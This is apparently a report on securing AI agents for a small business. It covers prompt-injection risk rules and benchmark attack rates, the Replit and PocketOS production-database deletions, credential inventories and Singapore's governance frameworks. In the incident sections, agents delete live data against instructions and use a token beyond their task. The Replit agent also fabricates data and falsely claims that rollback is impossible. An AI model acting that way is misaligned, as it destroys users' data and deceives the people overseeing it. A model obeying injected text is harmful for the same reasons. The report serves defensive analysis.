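Willison published his description of the lethal trifecta five days after the disclosure. He lists more than a dozen other products in which researchers had found similar problems since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data could leave, so the models could still be tricked. A company can do this for its own product, but it can't protect customers who combine tools themselves, as the shop has done.

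Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's rule and on a similar policy for the Chromium web browser. Each rule has three conditions.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | "Exposure to untrusted content" | The agent can "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| **Access** | "Access to your private data" | It can "have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
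| **Effect** | Any means to "externally communicate" that an attacker could use to steal the data | It can "change state or communicate externally" |
| **If all three apply** | Avoid the combination | Do not let the agent run autonomously |

Under the Rule of Two, an agent may meet at most two of the three conditions within a session. A new session starts with a fresh context window, which contains none of the earlier text. If an agent needs all three in one session, it must at least be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

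The lethal trifecta covers data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers harmful actions. Suppose the shop had an agent that read customers' emails and issued refunds but couldn't see any private records. The trifecta would not apply to this agent, but the Rule of Two would, because a payment system is sensitive and a refund changes its state.

Copilot met all three conditions of both rules, but a reviewer would have had to realise that displaying an answer could count as external communication. Willison explicitly says that loading an image, or even offering a link for someone to click, can send stolen data out. A reviewer who understood this would have seen from either rule, within minutes, that Copilot needed a fuller analysis. Applying the rules would not have revealed the flaw itself, which lay in the details of safeguards that Microsoft had already built.

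### The refund agent under the Rule of Two

The refund agent meets all three conditions, so the shop should not let it run unsupervised. The table compares it with three simpler versions.

| Version | Untrustworthy input | Sensitive systems or private data | Changes state or communicates externally | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Customers' emails | Order records, payment system | Sends replies, issues refunds | Needs supervision |
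| Replier, with no refund tool | Customers' emails | Order records | Sends replies | Needs supervision |
| Drafter, whose replies a person sends | Customers' emails | Order records | No | Passes |
| Agent for general questions, with no order records | Customers' emails | No | Sends replies | Passes |

Taking away the refund tool doesn't change the verdict, which may surprise a team that worries mainly about money.

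The version that only drafts replies passes because a person has to send them. Meta gives almost the same design as an example: an email assistant that can send a new message only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. But the drafter passes only if its screen loads nothing from the web. Otherwise, the agent can communicate externally before anyone presses "send", and the shop's system has the same weakness as Copilot.

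Meta's other suggestions are harder for a shop to use. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends, but a shop's customers are mostly strangers. The shop could remove the agent's access to order records, but then the agent could answer only general questions.

The remaining option is "another reliable means of validation", which Meta doesn't define in detail. Ordinary software could limit each session to orders placed from the sender's email address and send replies only to that address. A stranger who forged a customer's email address would gain little, because the reply would go to the real customer. The team would have to judge whether this counts as reliable validation, but it would protect addresses without requiring anyone to approve 300 replies a day. Refunds would need a separate check, such as whether the returned goods have arrived.

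### How often prompt injection works in late 2026

Supervision takes staff time, but newer models may not resist prompt injection well enough for the shop to do without it. Some resist injection very well in standard tests but much less well against an attacker that has been able to practise.

The security company Gray Swan worked with government AI institutes in the UK and the US to develop a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that a single attack on the model succeeded 0.1% of the time and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.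 In scenarios where the agent worked through tools, as the refund agent does, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.0%.

Gray Swan had collected those attacks in advance. Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give "a false sense of security", so it also reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models. The attacker then made 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which are detectors that check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

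| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The attacker had unusual advantages because it had practised on the same scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target system works and risks detection with every attempt. The scenarios also involved programming, and although Anthropic ran further tests on agents that operate a computer or a web browser, none of these closely resembles answering a shop's email.

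The summary of Anthropic's card accurately describes Fable 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark. But the trained attacker succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5 and about thirty times as often as against Sonnet 5, so a shop that relied on the summary alone could choose the model most vulnerable to that attacker. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly criticizes an earlier card for reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection less prominently than its reassuring headline.

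TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks that came through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The second result is more relevant to the shop because its refund agent receives emails from strangers.

The rates also change quickly. Anthropic reported that, in one test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5, and 29.7% against Mythos 5, another recent model. Upgrading an agent to a newer model can therefore make it easier to attack.

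### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker who fails can send another email at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

At 0.1% per email, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In practice the attempts are not independent, because some systems are much easier to break than others. Against Opus 5 with probes, 0.39% of attempts succeeded. By the formula, 200 attempts would break 54% of the scenarios, but the attacker broke 11 of 40, or 28%, because the successes were concentrated in a minority of weak scenarios. The Decoder reported the same pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, compared with the 99% the formula would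 give for a hundred.

The formula is therefore too pessimistic on average, but the average may not describe the shop's agent. It could resemble the scenarios where all 200 attempts failed or the ones where an attack succeeded. The team can find out only by testing its own system, and a small test won't reveal much. If 2% of hostile emails would succeed, a test with ten of them has an 82% chance of finding nothing.

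Repeated attempts may alert the shop's staff, but an attacker can make most of them elsewhere. The shop rents its model from a company that rents it to almost anyone, so an attacker could build an imitation of the shop's agent on the same model and test emails on it. The shop might then receive only the email that worked. An attacker can also send one email to many targets. Anthropic gives the example of a message sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent it works on.

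Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one success can do. If the payment system allowed only ten refunds a day in total, the shop would lose at most $1,000 a day to wrong refunds and might reasonably accept a 0.1% success rate. The same rate is harder to accept for attacks that leak customers' addresses, because the shop can't recover them. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to stop 95% of attacks, and says that in web security this is "very much a failing grade". The best models now do far better than 95% against a single attempt, but his objection still applies wherever one success could cause serious harm.

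### What the rules leave out

According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a diagram that accompanied the Rule of Two labels every combination of two conditions "Safe". That label is too strong, because the agent for general questions passes the rule, yet a hostile email could still get it to send insults or false promises from the shop's address. Meta is more careful in its text, where it says that the rule is aimed at the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't deal with lesser ones, such as misinformation in a reply. Meta also acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it, a weakness the drafter has.

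Neither rule depends on how large the loss could be. An agent that issues refunds gets the same verdict whether its limit is $5 or $5,000, although the higher limit justifies more analysis. The rules also flag many ordinary products, because a useful support agent normally reads strangers' messages, looks up private records and replies. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background agents, for which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. For a small team, the rules work best as a quick check on whether to look further, followed by an estimate of worst-case exposure.

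Both rules also assume that someone is attacking. Meta lists agents' mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the risks that its Rule of Two doesn't cover. In one of Meta's own examples, a coding agent that reads only trusted data satisfies the rule even if it can change a company's live systems without asking anyone. Such an agent can do serious damage by mistake.

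## Coding agents that deleted production databases

Coding agents have already deleted live databases at two small companies. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored beside it. No attacker was involved in either incident. Written instructions to the agents should have prevented both deletions, but the agents had enough access to delete the data anyway.

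### Replit and Jason Lemkin's contacts

Replit is a website where people build apps by telling an AI agent what they want, often without reading the code it writes. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days using the agent to build the user-facing part of a database of business contacts.

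The agent could change and delete those contacts. SaaStr admits in its account of the incident that the team never realized the preview version and the live app shared one database. Replit supplied both the database and the agent, so Lemkin probably never saw a password or a list of permissions.

TechTarget reports that on 17 July, the day before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs by "creating fake data, fake reports". He also declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, during the freeze, the agent ran a command that usually changes a database's structure to match the code. The command deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

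The only explanation for the deletion comes from the agent. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes screenshots in which it wrote that it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". A model generated that text when Lemkin asked it to explain itself, so it isn't a record of what caused the deletion. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state and that there were no automatic backups. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. According to Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, a rollback covered database changes.

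The accounts conflict on who recovered the data and how much work was lost. Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery, while Lemkin says he did it himself, using Replit's rollback feature. According to heise online, Lemkin said that the data was real but the app was only a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent building the app before the deletion, and much of that work presumably survived.

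Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduces. He promised a refund, an investigation, a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans, and separate databases for development and live use. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit soon released the separate databases in a test version. They don't protect every app, because users can still connect their own database, and Replit warns in its current documentation that an app may then use that one instead. SaaStr welcomed the changes but said users still had no way to enforce a freeze.

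### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. PocketOS rented its servers from the hosting company Railway.

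By Crane's account, the deletion took four steps:

1. The agent ran into a login problem in staging and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk.
2. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion command. Railway's system carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation.
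4. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He says Railway's sign-up process for tokens didn't warn him that this one could also delete a database.

It is less clear which instruction the agent broke. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion. Crane still treats it as a breach of an explicit safety rule. The agent also seems to have had a rule against guessing, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As in Lemkin's case,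 the explanation is the model's own text and may not describe what led to the deletion.

Railway employee Abdelwahab's reply for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's account in important ways.

| Question | Crane, about a day after the deletion | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token has full powers | Yes, narrower kinds existed, but this token covered the whole account |
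| Did a recent backup survive? | The newest one he could restore was three months old | Railway had separate disaster backups at another site |
| What did PocketOS lose? | Three months of reservations and new customer accounts | Nothing permanently, because Railway recovered all the data |

The two accounts of the backups are compatible. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and Crane was writing before Railway had told him whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware later confirmed that PocketOS got its data back. But on the Saturday morning, drivers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

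Both sides have a point about the token. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment, such as staging. A staging token would have saved the database. But Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do, not only where it worked. None of the three kinds appears to allow changes to web addresses while forbidding deletions, so a token for managing the live service's addresses might still have been able to delete the database.

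Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API, which programs and agents use, had no such delay. Railway has since added one and now delays the deletion of backups as well. It has also promised to show more clearly how much access each token gives.

### Listing what the agent can reach

Lemkin wanted a usable contacts app, but the agent's access let it erase the contacts. The gap between the task and the agent's access was wider at PocketOS, because nobody had given the agent the token. The agent could read the files on a developer's machine, so it had the privileges of every password and key saved there. A team that considers only the accounts it set up for the agent will miss those privileges.

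A credential inventory lists every login, key and token that an agent could reach. To make one, someone searches the files and settings of the machine where the agent runs, including those unrelated to its task. For each credential, they look up what the issuing service allows, write down the most damaging command it would accept, and note whether anyone could undo the result. They also check whether one credential can be used to obtain another.

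For Lemkin, the inventory would have had one important line, the connection to the database. In a couple of minutes, he could have changed a contact in the preview version and checked whether it also changed in the live app.

Listing the PocketOS token in an inventory would have been easier than working out what it could do. Crane believed that it managed web addresses, so an inventory based on his belief would have made it look harmless. To see the danger, he would have had to ask Railway what the token allowed, or assume that it could do anything in the account until he learned otherwise. The risk to backups was already in Railway's documentation, from which Crane quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups". With that line and the cautious assumption, the inventory would have listed the token's worst use as "delete the live database and its backups".

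The inventory is fairly quick. At a rough guess, it takes 20 minutes to search a machine with a program that looks for saved credentials, and ten minutes to investigate each one. A developer's laptop with twelve credentials would then take 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the refund agent's own server, with four, would take an hour. The student teams that used STRIDE on the newspaper system spent 25 person-hours on average. An inventory covers much less, but it directly identifies the privileges that determine worst-case exposure.

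The refund agent's inventory might look like this:

| Credential | Intended use | What else it might allow | Worst use | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox login | Read and answer customers' emails | Opening password-reset emails for other accounts | Take over every account registered to the support address | Partly, with a lot of work |
| Order database login | Look up orders | Changing and deleting orders, if the shop reused its website's login | Delete every order | Only from a backup |
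| Payment key | Refund up to $100 on an order | Refunding any number of orders | Refund every recent order | Partly |
| Key for the AI company | Run the model | Unlimited use, if nobody set a spending cap | Run up a large bill | Probably not |

The mailbox, which looks like the least dangerous of the four, may give the agent access to other accounts. If the shop registered its web hosting under the support address, the agent may be able to reset that password and take control of the website. The shop can remove this danger by moving any accounts registered there to another address. It can also give the agent a read-only database login.

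An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone saves a new key on the machine, so each new key should trigger another review. The inventory also does little to identify harm an agent can do with access it legitimately needs, such as emailing an address to the wrong customer.

### Which fixes work when the model is wrong

Some safeguards depend on the model behaving well, while others limit the damage when it doesn't.

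| Fix | What happened in the two incidents | Does it work when the model errs? |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Both agents had them and deleted the data anyway | No |
| Approval prompts | Railway asked for confirmation on its website but not through its API | Only if the agent can't answer or bypass the prompt and a person reads it |
| Narrower credentials | The PocketOS token covered the whole account | Yes, for anything the credential doesn't allow |
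| Separate test and live systems | Lemkin's app had one database for both; PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked outside it | Yes, if no credential within reach works on both |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Railway's offsite copies survived, and so did the earlier state that Lemkin restored | Yes, for deleted or altered data |

Written instructions may make mistakes rarer, and they take almost no effort to write. But the model that has to follow them is the one whose mistakes they are meant to prevent. Lemkin's eleven warnings didn't stop his agent. Crane likewise described the system prompts that AI companies build into their products as "advisory, not enforcing".

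An approval prompt can stop a mistaken action only on the routes that have one. The PocketOS agent used the API, so it did not encounter the confirmation on Railway's website. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type the name itself, so the text message is safer. Email would be a poor choice for the refund agent, which could open the request in the support mailbox and approve it. People also often approve prompts without reading them.

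Narrower credentials don't have this problem, because the payment system or database rejects a forbidden command regardless of the model's reasoning, but they don't prevent misuse of the access they allow. Abdelwahab recommends a newer way for agents to connect to Railway, with short-lived access to chosen projects and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" through it is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing.

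Lemkin had no separate test system. PocketOS had one, but its agent deleted the live database while working in the test system, because the token gave it access to the live database too. A team therefore needs to keep a separate test database and make sure that nothing on the test machine can log in to the live one.

Backups are the only one of these fixes that clearly worked in both cases, although neither Lemkin nor Crane knew at first that he could get his data back. A team should therefore restore a backup once before release, to check that it works and learn how long restoring takes. It should also compare any recovery window with its working hours. If an agent deletes the shop's orders at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

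If the refund agent deleted order records, the shop could restore them from backups, but it couldn't use backups to recall an email or recover a refund. The shop needs limits that apply before the agent sends emails or pays refunds, such as a daily cap on refunds.

### How common unauthorised actions are

Salt Security, which sells software for securing AI agents, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and 49.8% had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past 12 months. In late 2026 this was widely reported as half of companies having had an agent do something unauthorised. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) stated in its November headline that half of companies "confirm" such actions, although the figure includes suspected ones. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) had already covered the survey on 14 October.

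The survey question in Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) covered any action that the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". Even fetching a harmless web page would count if nobody expected the agent to do it. Among those who answered yes, 41.9% said that an agent had modified or deleted data, which is about 21% of all respondents. That category is closer to what happened to Lemkin and Crane, but it includes anything from one wrong entry to a lost database.

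Only 12.5% of respondents said that their organisation could consistently trace everything all its agents did, so many may not have been able to answer accurately. Some of the suspected actions may never have happened, and some organisations that answered no may have missed real ones.

Other surveys give different figures, partly because they asked different questions.

| Survey | Who paid for it | What respondents reported | Share |
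|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Security, 2026 | Salt Security | An unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action, confirmed or suspected | 49.8% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% |
| Enterprise Management Associates, 2026 | Cequence Security | Agents acting outside their intended scope | 65% |
| SailPoint, 2025 | SailPoint | Unintended actions | 80% |

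All four sponsors sell security products, so they benefit from high numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports on the Enterprise Management Associates survey of 202 technology and security leaders. Only 29% reported a measurable impact on their organisation, less than half the headline figure. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The SailPoint figure, which CFO Dive reported, includes sharing inappropriate data and gaining unauthorised access to systems.

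None of these figures gives the risk from a single agent, because each company counts once however many agents it has. If agents err independently, the formula for repeated attacks also applies to a company with many agents. For a company to have a 50% chance of at least one unauthorised action in a year, each agent's chance would have to be 50% if the company has one agent, 6.7% if it has ten, and 0.7% if it has a hundred. The shop has one agent, so it can't tell from the survey whether to expect an unauthorised action every other year or less than once a century. It also can't tell how much the risk depends on what an agent does, and most of the surveyed organisations probably use agents with broader access than the shop's.

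### What gets reported and what looks obvious afterwards

Incident collections have a similar problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate from these cases would require knowing how many agents were running at the time, and people don't report databases that agents left intact. Cyera, too, sells security products. Small losses are also less likely to become public than large ones, and Crane sought publicity for his case by asking reporters to contact him.

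First reports also tend to persist. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written incident record dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss", but Railway recovered the data. A team that relied on the record would overestimate the permanent damage and miss the evidence that offsite backups work.

The missing check looks easier in hindsight than it was. Anyone who knows how the PocketOS story ends will look first at the token for web addresses. Before 24 April, that token was one string in one file, and the same machine may have held others just as powerful that never caused any trouble. An inventory would have flagged those too. Crane could have learned from it that a deletion was possible, which is enough to estimate worst-case exposure, but not that one was likely.

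Extra warnings matter little when the remedy is deleting an unused token, which takes a minute, but they matter more when it is rebuilding the way an app connects to its database. To find out whether inventories are worth that much effort, researchers would have to inventory many agents' credentials before anything went wrong, then count how often the flagged credentials led to harm.

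## Dayos and Singapore's framework: setting scrutiny action by action

A credential inventory shows what an agent could do, but a team must still decide which of those actions need a person's attention. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI agents for business software, made that decision separately for each type of request its own IT agent receives. The case appears in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy.

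### Three questions, three tiers

Dayos replaced ServiceNow, the commercial ticketing system it used for internal IT requests, with an agent built on its own product, Hero. The switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every ticket, assesses how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of ticket before the launch on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores set the ticket type's tier, which determined what the agent may do.

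| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose an action and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of financial accounts, corrections to links between systems, diagnosis of failed connections | Investigate and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
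| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

For every Tier 1 action, the agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was. A designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these records "biweekly", which could mean twice a week or every two weeks. Nobody has to approve hundreds of password resets, so engineers spend their time on Tiers 2 and 3.

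IMDA suggests checking whether approvers, such as the engineers in Tier 2, are paying attention by measuring how often they reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to decide. A very low rejection rate or very fast approvals may mean people have stopped reading the proposals. The Dayos case includes neither figure.

### Can Dayos really undo everything in Tier 1?

The case for automating Tier 1 is convincing for status enquiries but much less so for access requests. The argument is that mistakes cause no lasting damage because every action in the tier is reversible. If the agent wrongly gives a contractor access to the payroll folder on Monday and the reviewer notices on Friday, however, the contractor may already have copied everyone's salary. Dayos can withdraw the access in seconds, but that won't recover the copied data.

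Password resets have a similar problem. If a stranger impersonates an employee and gets a new password, a later reset locks him out but doesn't recover the information he already read. The confirmation step doesn't help, because the stranger who asked for the reset is also the one confirming it.

The boundary between the tiers is also unclear. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, yet granting access normally means changing someone's permissions. Dayos may reserve Tier 1 for routine requests, such as a licence for a program that everyone is entitled to use, but the published case doesn't explain the difference. The agent classifies the tickets itself, so it might put a request for "access to the release system" in either tier.

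Technical limits could make a wrong classification harmless. In a press release on 22 May, Dayos (2026) stated that access controls on the agent's tools block unauthorised actions regardless of the model's reasoning. But an agent that fulfils access requests needs a tool for granting access. The harm a misread ticket can do depends on what that tool can grant, which Dayos has not published.

The audit is a weak safeguard against rare mistakes. Suppose the agent carries out 600 Tier 1 actions between two audits, six of them wrong, and the reviewer checks 60 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the six is about 53%. The reviewer could use the same hours better by checking every access grant and only a few status enquiries. Dayos could also make new access expire after a day unless a manager confirms it, which would limit the damage from mistakes the reviewer never sees.

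When scoring an action, a team should ask both whether someone can undo it and what someone could do with the result in the meantime. Scored this way, a status enquiry stays in Tier 1, and access to payroll moves up to Tier 2.

It is hard to know whether any of this has mattered in practice. The case is the company's own account, and it doesn't report error rates, how many tickets the agent handled, how often users objected to its proposals or what the audits found. Dayos also uses the case to sell Hero, which starts at $60,000 a year.

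Even the headline figure has changed. In the framework, Tier 1 makes up 60% of tickets and is "fully automated". When Dayos (2026) announced a new release of Hero on 18 June, it said the agent resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets" autonomously. If both figures are right, the agent resolves 36% of all tickets by itself. One figure may be a mistake, but a buyer who wants to know how much work the agent saves can't tell whether it resolves 60% of all tickets or 36%.

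### The framework's risk factors

IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It covers four areas: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, knew of no other formal framework dedicated to agents, although another Singapore agency had published one in 2025. They reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and labelled only one empirical, so there is little research on whether following such guidance prevents harm.

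The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood and lists factors that affect each. The refund agent is a mixed case.

| Factor | Affects | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the work | Impact | Low for payments, though each one is small |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads names and home addresses |
| Access to external systems | Both | Reads strangers' emails, answers them and uses a payment system |
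| Scope of actions | Impact | Few tools, but one of them moves money |
| Reversibility | Impact | Refunds are partly reversible, emails are not |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Works alone on refunds up to $100 |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Low for most emails, higher for disputes |
| Dependence on outside suppliers | Likelihood | Rents its model from another company |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low, with a single agent |

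External access raises both the likelihood and the severity of harm, because an agent connected to the outside world is easier to attack and can do more damage there. IMDA treats reversibility more strictly than the Dayos case does, warning that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Granting access creates no contract, but similar reasoning applies because reversibility depends on what follows from the action.

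IMDA gives the factors no weights and sets no threshold, so two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether the agent is safe enough. It leaves the organisation to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is tolerable. A team can use the list to identify what matters, but not to decide when it has done enough analysis.

The advice on change management is more specific. IMDA recommends that organisations define their re-review triggers in advance, and it includes changes in the business, in the law and in the agent's performance as well as technical ones. The depth of the review then depends on the change:

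- Minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, may get a lighter review.
- Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full one.
- Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate reassessment of the risk.

This is a sensible way to save work, but treating changes to instructions as minor is risky. If the shop changes "refund when the goods have arrived" to "refund when the customer has posted the goods", that one-line edit gives dishonest customers a new way to get paid. The amount of review should depend on what the instruction controls. A new greeting needs almost no checking, while any edit to the refund conditions should count as material unless separate software enforces them.

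### OpenClaw, an agent that starts with too much access

Dayos chose what its agent could do before launching it, whereas people who install OpenClaw have to take access away from theirs. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat programs such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project and became very popular after its release in November 2025.

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw. By default, it has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, so it can open any file the user can. Once someone connects it to a shared chat channel, it may take instructions from anyone there. Users can extend it with "skills", instruction files that often come from strangers. One security company found 341 malicious skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. By late April, a database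 of software vulnerabilities listed more than 400 for OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

IMDA advises against using the open-source version for critical work, including financial transactions, which rules it out for the refund agent. For other uses, IMDA suggests several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything. Each should have its own accounts and run on a separate machine without sensitive data. Agents may fully automate low-risk tasks, but the system should enforce human approval for irreversible ones.

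IMDA also recommends testing the safeguards by trying to break them. In one test, the tester asks the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read and checks that the attempt fails. In another, the tester tells the agent to "clean up the folder" and checks that it shows what it plans to delete and waits for approval. The shop could do the same in a few minutes by having a test copy of its agent attempt a $101 refund.

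The case study contains 27 recommendations, from user training to routing all of the agent's internet traffic through a checkpoint. IMDA notes that personal experiments, internal tools and customer-facing agents need different levels of protection, but it doesn't say which recommendations apply to each, so a small team has to work out which ones it can skip.

### From capabilities to risks to controls

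GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds the government's digital services, has a more mechanical method for deciding what to skip, called the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework. It is separate from the twelve-dimension scoring scheme by Liu and colleagues, which is also abbreviated ARC. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue that writing a customised risk assessment for every agent is unsustainable, and that threat modelling is too complex for developers without security training. They instead offer a ready-made register in which developers can look up risks.

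A capability is something the agent can do by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments. Khoo and colleagues analyse capabilities rather than individual tools because many tools do the same thing and new ones appear constantly. Each capability is linked to risks in the register, and each risk to recommended controls. For the refund agent, the capability "business transactions" carries the risk of unauthorised transactions. One control is to let the agent only propose payments and have separate software decide whether to make them.

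The register lists 46 risks. Some, which GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* calls baseline risks, apply to every agent. They come from the model, its tools, instructions and memory, and how the system is put together. The others apply only to agents with a particular capability. The controls have three levels.

| Level | What a team must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Cardinal | Adopt it | Log everything that goes into and comes out of the model |
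| 1, Standard | Adopt it or adapt it meaningfully | Let the agent propose transactions while separate software executes them |
| 2, Best Practice | Consider it, especially for high-risk systems | Give the agent no personal data unless strictly necessary |

A low-risk agent gets a lighter review, partly because it has fewer capabilities and so fewer risks to assess. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, drops those below the organisation's threshold, and looks up controls only for the rest. Level 2 controls are also mainly for high-risk systems.

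Khoo and colleagues demonstrate this with two invented agents. An agent that searches the web and writes research reports starts with 38 risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, which lead to 17 controls. An agent that builds web apps for people who can't program starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because its company is more cautious and sets the likelihood threshold at 3. The published register contains only 46 risks, so the examples seem to rely on an earlier version. The exact counts therefore matter less than the proportions. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

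### The refund agent in GovTech's framework

The refund agent has at least five of the listed capabilities. It converses in ordinary language, chooses between tools, sends official messages without a person checking them, makes business transactions and reads stored data. The current register links these capabilities to 15 risks, and the baseline adds 18. Scoring all 33 at three minutes each would take a little over an hour and a half.

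GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* defines the impact scores partly in money. A loss under $10,000 that harms nobody scores 2, and a loss between $10,000 and $100,000 scores 3. It suggests that online retailers keep any risk that scores at least 3 for both impact and likelihood. Some of the refund agent's risks might come out like this:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
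| One wrong refund of $100 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 200 wrong refunds in a weekend, costing $20,000 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
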